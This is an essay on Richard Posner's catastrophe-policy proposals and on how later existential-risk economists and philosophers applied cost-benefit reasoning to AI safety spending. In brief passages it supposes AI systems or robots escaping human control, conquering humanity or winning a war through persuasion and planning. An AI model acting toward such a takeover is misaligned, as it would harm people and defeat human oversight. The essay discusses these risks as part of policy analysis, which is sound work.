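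### International agencies and an emissions tax

For climate change, Posner proposed an international environmental protection agency under the United Nations, which would enforce a stronger version of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. He also wanted a substantial tax on emissions. He expected people to keep buying fossil fuels at first, so the tax would do little immediate economic damage, but it would give companies a strong reason to develop clean energy and ways to capture carbon. Parson thinks the tax is about right in principle, though Posner doesn't say how large it should be or how governments should phase it in.

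An emissions tax suits a harm that builds up from many small contributions. The robot conquest Posner imagined could come from a single project, and a tax would not stop that project if its owner could pay.

His plan for biological weapons is a closer model for AI. A second international agency would set standards for securing laboratories, keep dangerous people away from lethal germs and the training to use them, and regulate what scientists publish. A "greatly strengthened Interpol" would enforce the rules. Most of this could apply to AI, with advanced chips and model files in place of germs, although Posner doesn't suggest it.

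Stone doubts that international agencies would work, because nobody could force the United States to obey them. He puts more hope in California, where a 2002 law required limits on greenhouse gas emissions from new cars, starting with 2009 models. Californians bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so manufacturers might find it easier to meet the state's standard everywhere.

Posner replied to conservatives who worried about sovereignty that the United States usually dominates international organizations and, when it doesn't, "ignores them with impunity". That may reassure Americans, but it supports Stone's objection, since an agency that the most powerful country can ignore won't restrain that country's laboratories. McCluskey adds that Posner misunderstood the worry, which is that a single world authority would have the usual faults of a monopoly because people could no longer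 choose between governments.

### Foreign students and American lawyers

Posner considered restricting foreigners' study of advanced science because he feared bioterrorism. Geertz reports that he wanted to re-examine the policy of open access to American universities because some students go home with anti-American feelings. In Stone's milder account, Posner rejected a complete ban because students would go to other countries instead, and a ban could damage foreign relations and weaken American universities. He concluded that existing limits on access to the most lethal germs were enough. The objection that students would go elsewhere would also apply to AI, which they can learn in many countries and often without a laboratory.

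Posner also wanted law students to show competence in mathematics, statistics and a natural science. His model was antitrust law, where most lawyers aren't economists but know enough economics to work with them. Stone points out that Posner had earlier argued for cutting law school to two years, and that he offers no cost-benefit analysis of a requirement that would presumably lengthen it. Rosen thinks Posner simply wanted to produce polymaths like himself. The science requirement is still one of the easiest proposals to extend to AI, because a judge ruling on a claim about a model's safety would do better knowing what safety tests can measure.

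### Surveillance and police powers

Posner's most far-reaching proposals concern terrorism. He treats civil liberties as a balance between liberty and security, "with neither entitled to priority", and suggests that people may have to learn to live with comprehensive surveillance. He is willing to consider torture and the punishment of terrorists' families. He considers the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance and detention powers after the September 11 attacks, mild compared with the anti-communist measures of the 1950s. He argues that war already justifies censorship and conscription because of the danger it poses, not because of its legal status.

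Parson has some sympathy with this. Another huge attack would probably bring much harsher restrictions than anything Posner proposes, so people who care about liberty have a reason to prevent one. But he finds the argument one-sided, because Posner scolds civil libertarians for ignoring security without asking whether security officials can be trusted to respect liberty. Much of the evidence would also have to stay secret, and Parson is "deeply skeptical" about who could make these decisions fairly.

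Rosen adds that Posner never produces the calculation he demands from his opponents. After discussing torture at length, Posner admits that he has "no idea" whether it is necessary. Civil libertarians, meanwhile, had weighed costs and benefits when they opposed a plan to screen air travelers by data-mining. Even if the system wrongly flagged only 1% of 300 million travelers, 3 million innocent people would be accused.

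Mises Daily objects that every remedy in the book gives more power to the state, even though governments killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century. Posner replies to such critics that there must be "some room" to reduce liberties from their historically high level without causing a political disaster. That is probably true of any single measure, but McCluskey worries about what happens after several, because people are bad at judging each case rationally and governments also restrict liberty to protect their own power.

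Posner meant these powers for human terrorists. They could help police catch someone who used AI to make a weapon, but they would do nothing about a company that accidentally lost control of its robots, which is closer to the danger he described. The closest he came to proposing punishment for dangerous software was his demand that creators of computer viruses serve at least five years in prison, which Parson calls a "strange rant".

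### The review board and the rules of 2026

No law or company policy described here gives an outside board the power that Posner wanted, but some perform some of its functions. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. OpenAI's policy is the closest of the three to Posner's board because the review happens before the next step rather than after an incident. But OpenAI runs the review itself,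 and Posner objected to much the same arrangement when Brookhaven chose the physicists who would judge its collider.

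## How later writers on existential risk used the book

Philosophers and economists who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future) cite the book as an early serious book on extinction, or as a precedent for comparing the cost of preventing a catastrophe with the value of the lives at stake. They cite other writers when they discuss the danger from AI.

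### One of three serious books

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper. Seven years later, in *The Future of Humanity*, he complained that scholars had neglected the subject. He counted three serious books on it, by the philosopher John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees and Posner, and one major paper, which was his own.

Leslie put the chance that humanity dies out within five centuries at 30%. Rees thought humanity had no better than even odds of surviving this century, and Bostrom argued in his paper that the chance of existential disaster in the same period was at least 25%. Bostrom reports that Posner gives no number but rates the risk "significant".

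That word refers to the survival of humanity in general, not to AI. On the next page, Bostrom cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for the claim that superintelligent machines could determine whether humanity has a future. He admits that his list may be biased, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

"Significant" is also hard to reconcile with the probabilities Posner did use. An accelerator accident at 1 in 10 million a year and an extinction-sized asteroid at 1 in 50 million a year add up to only about 1 in 80,000 over a century. If the total risk is significant, nearly all of it must come from dangers whose probability he never estimated.

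### A chapter in the same volume as AI

*Public policy towards catastrophe*, Posner's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 volume, also covers the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the 2005 flooding of New Orleans, and much of it is about global warming. It never mentions AI. It refers readers to the volume's chapters on asteroids and on physics disasters, but not to the AI chapter, which comes just before the physics one.

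Yudkowsky's reference list for the AI chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume includes Bostrom, Moravec and even *The Matrix*, but not Posner. Still, his warning that people unthinkingly give machines human motives can be read as a criticism of Posner's two pages on robots. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the AI agent in *The Matrix* whose face shows disgust at humanity. The robots Posner imagines, which might want slaves or a zoo, also have human sorts of motives.

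Yudkowsky also thinks people underestimate AI when they associate "intelligence" with chess or abstract mathematics, because intelligence includes persuading people and planning far ahead. This supports Posner's conclusion that machines might win a war, but for a broader reason than their skill at a warlike game.

The AI chapter also raises a problem for Posner's method. Yudkowsky points out that there is no record of past AI disasters from which to estimate a probability, as there is for asteroids, and no well-tested theory that limits the probability, as physics does for particle accelerators. He finds the risk more worrying because of this.

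### When waiting makes sense

In the book, Posner set distant technologies aside because there would be time to learn about them. In his 2008 chapter, he works out when waiting to learn is a good idea, as part of a discussion of the climate. That discussion is the most useful part of the chapter for thinking about AI.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that warming will cause a loss of $1 trillion in 2024, and controls costing $500 billion today would prevent it. The controls pass a simple cost-benefit test, because the expected loss is $700 billion. But suppose that scientists will know for certain by 2014 whether the loss is coming, and that controls started then would still work. Waiting is now better, because there is a 30% chance that nobody will have to pay for the controls. Posner puts the expected cost of waiting at $297.5 billion in today's money.

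He then adds the option of imposing modest controls today at a cost of $100 billion. These would push companies to develop better technology, which would halve the later bill to $250 billion. Posner calculates that the $100 billion would lower the expected later cost by $127.5 billion, to $170 billion.

Posner gets the discounting wrong. At his rate of 3% a year, $500 billion due in ten years is worth about $372 billion today, not $425 billion. With this corrected, the expected cost of waiting is about $260 billion. The early controls save about half of that, or $130 billion, so his conclusion still holds.

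In this example, the best choice is a cheap early investment, followed by waiting, then full controls today. Posner rejects simply waiting in the case of the real climate because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so delay means deeper cuts later. Abrupt warming could also come before scientists have their answer.

Posner doesn't apply this reasoning to machines, but it carries over fairly easily. Spending on early AI safety research would take the place of the $100 billion. The research could be worth paying for even if dangerous machines were decades away and might never arrive, as long as it made them much cheaper to control later. This is a better way to treat a distant technology than leaving it out, as the book does.

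### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They call Posner's book "one precedent in the literature" for this argument.

Shulman and Thornley criticize an argument popular with longtermists, people who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future. The argument is that if it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, then almost any sacrifice today is worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley note that Posner had made a similar point. They think voters would never accept a policy based on this argument, so they ask what governments should spend if future generations don't count at all.

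They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as killing at least 5 billion people. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

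Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade. If it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year, so the package passes a cost-benefit test. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With less cautious assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

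Shulman and Thornley don't need to decide whether Posner was right to value a life at $50,000, because the risks they estimate are far above his cutoff of 1 in a million.

The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's argument is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which rests on intuition rather than evidence. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and they judge it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

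AI is also a small part of the package, with up to $10 billion for research on safety and governance, compared with about $300 billion for pandemic measures. On their most cautious figures, the AI research would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody has shown that the research would achieve it.

Shulman and Thornley offer a neater way to include future people than doubling the world's population, as Posner does. Governments could count what living citizens would willingly pay to benefit future generations. If each citizen would pay only $5 a year, the United States could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could begin to rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley take the underlying idea from "Posner and Sunstein", where Posner is Richard's son Eric.

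### An economist's answer for AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, takes the cost-benefit approach furthest. Jones cites Posner's book and a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny for the argument that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid existential risks. But when he lists people who made the case for worrying about AI, he names only Bill Joy, Bostrom, Rees and Yudkowsky, not Posner.

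Jones begins with a rough calculation. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000.

His model makes this more precise. People divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI, which either kills everyone or doesn't at the end of a period of about ten years. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar of consumption would be worth more to them than the extra chance of survival it could buy. This gives:

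*safety spending ÷ consumption = elasticity × risk × value of remaining life*

The elasticity again measures how strongly the risk responds to spending, and the value of remaining life is in years of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 for the elasticity, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of remaining life, which gives 1.8%.

The equation has the same form as the corrected version of Posner's formula, but Jones starts with a probability and works out what governments ought to spend.

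In the full model the elasticity changes with the amount spent. Jones assumes a 1% risk over the decade, half of which no amount of money could remove. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

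Because all of these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, or about $280 billion a year for the United States, and zero in 33%.

So the average combines sharply different results, which depend largely on how effective the spending is. The 1% risk isn't too high an assumption, since Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But nobody has measured how much a given sum would reduce the risk, so he has to assume a figure. If the assumed risk over the decade is lowered to 0.1% and everything else stays at its starting value, the best level of spending falls to zero.

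A risk of 0.1% a decade is still about 1,000 times the risk that made Posner want to close RHIC. The two results are compatible because closing a single machine removes the whole danger at a small cost, while Jones assumes that reducing the danger from AI is very expensive. A cheap and effective safeguard could be worth having even where general spending is not justified under Jones's model.

Jones had also asked how much risk of extinction is worth taking for the benefits of AI, a question close to Posner's about near-gods. Posner refused that trade, but Jones found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. His conclusion depends on valuing the extra years of life highly.

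### An illustration: Posner's formula applied to AI

Posner never applied his inverse formula to AI, so the calculation here is only an illustration. It needs a figure for annual spending on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing the risk of a global catastrophe from AI at less than $100 million a year, but their source is Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

Funding has grown a lot since then. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the grantmaker Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025. The total on its website then rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, and at that rate would rise by about $354 million over the full year. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million. The three add up to nearly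 $500 million, though some of it may go to other causes.

The table divides each spending figure by two estimates of the loss. Both use Posner's total of 12 billion lives, but the first uses his reduced value per life and the second uses the ordinary American value.

| Loss from extinction | Implied annual risk, spending $100 million | Implied annual risk, spending $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $600 trillion ($50,000 a life) | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
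| $84,000 trillion ($7 million a life) | 1 in 840 million | 1 in 168 million |

Jones starts by assuming a probability of 1% over a decade, or about 1 in 1,000 a year. Even the highest probability in the table is about 1,200 times smaller than that, and the lowest is 840,000 times smaller.

Posner's rule is to use the ordinary value of a life for any risk above 1 in a million, so anyone who accepts a figure like Jones's should use the second row. But $7 million is too high for the world as a whole, because the value of a statistical life rises with income. Posner declined to use it for most of the tsunami's victims for that reason. Counting only 330 million Americans at $7 million each gives an implied risk of 1 in 4.6 million for the higher spending figure.

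Posner's rule also causes a problem when the formula is used in reverse to infer a probability from spending, because the value of a life depends on that probability. If spending is between $600 million and $84 billion a year, neither value is consistent with the probability it produces. The low value gives a probability above 1 in a million, where the rule requires the ordinary value, and the ordinary value gives a probability below 1 in a million, where the rule requires the low one. Spending on AI safety is already close to the bottom of that range.

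The result can't show that more money would help. In Jones's starting case the elasticity is about 0.275, so even a government spending the ideal amount would appear to underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly four. A gap of 1,200 is far larger, but it exists only if the risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year, and the formula provides no evidence for that. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 1.2 million, and accepts Posner's $50,000, would find the spending about right.

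The $500 million also excludes spending by governments and AI companies. Much of the companies' work is hard to classify, because making a model follow instructions is both a safety measure and a product improvement. A review board with the power to stop a dangerous project might reduce the risk more than a large research budget, but it would add little to the spending figure.
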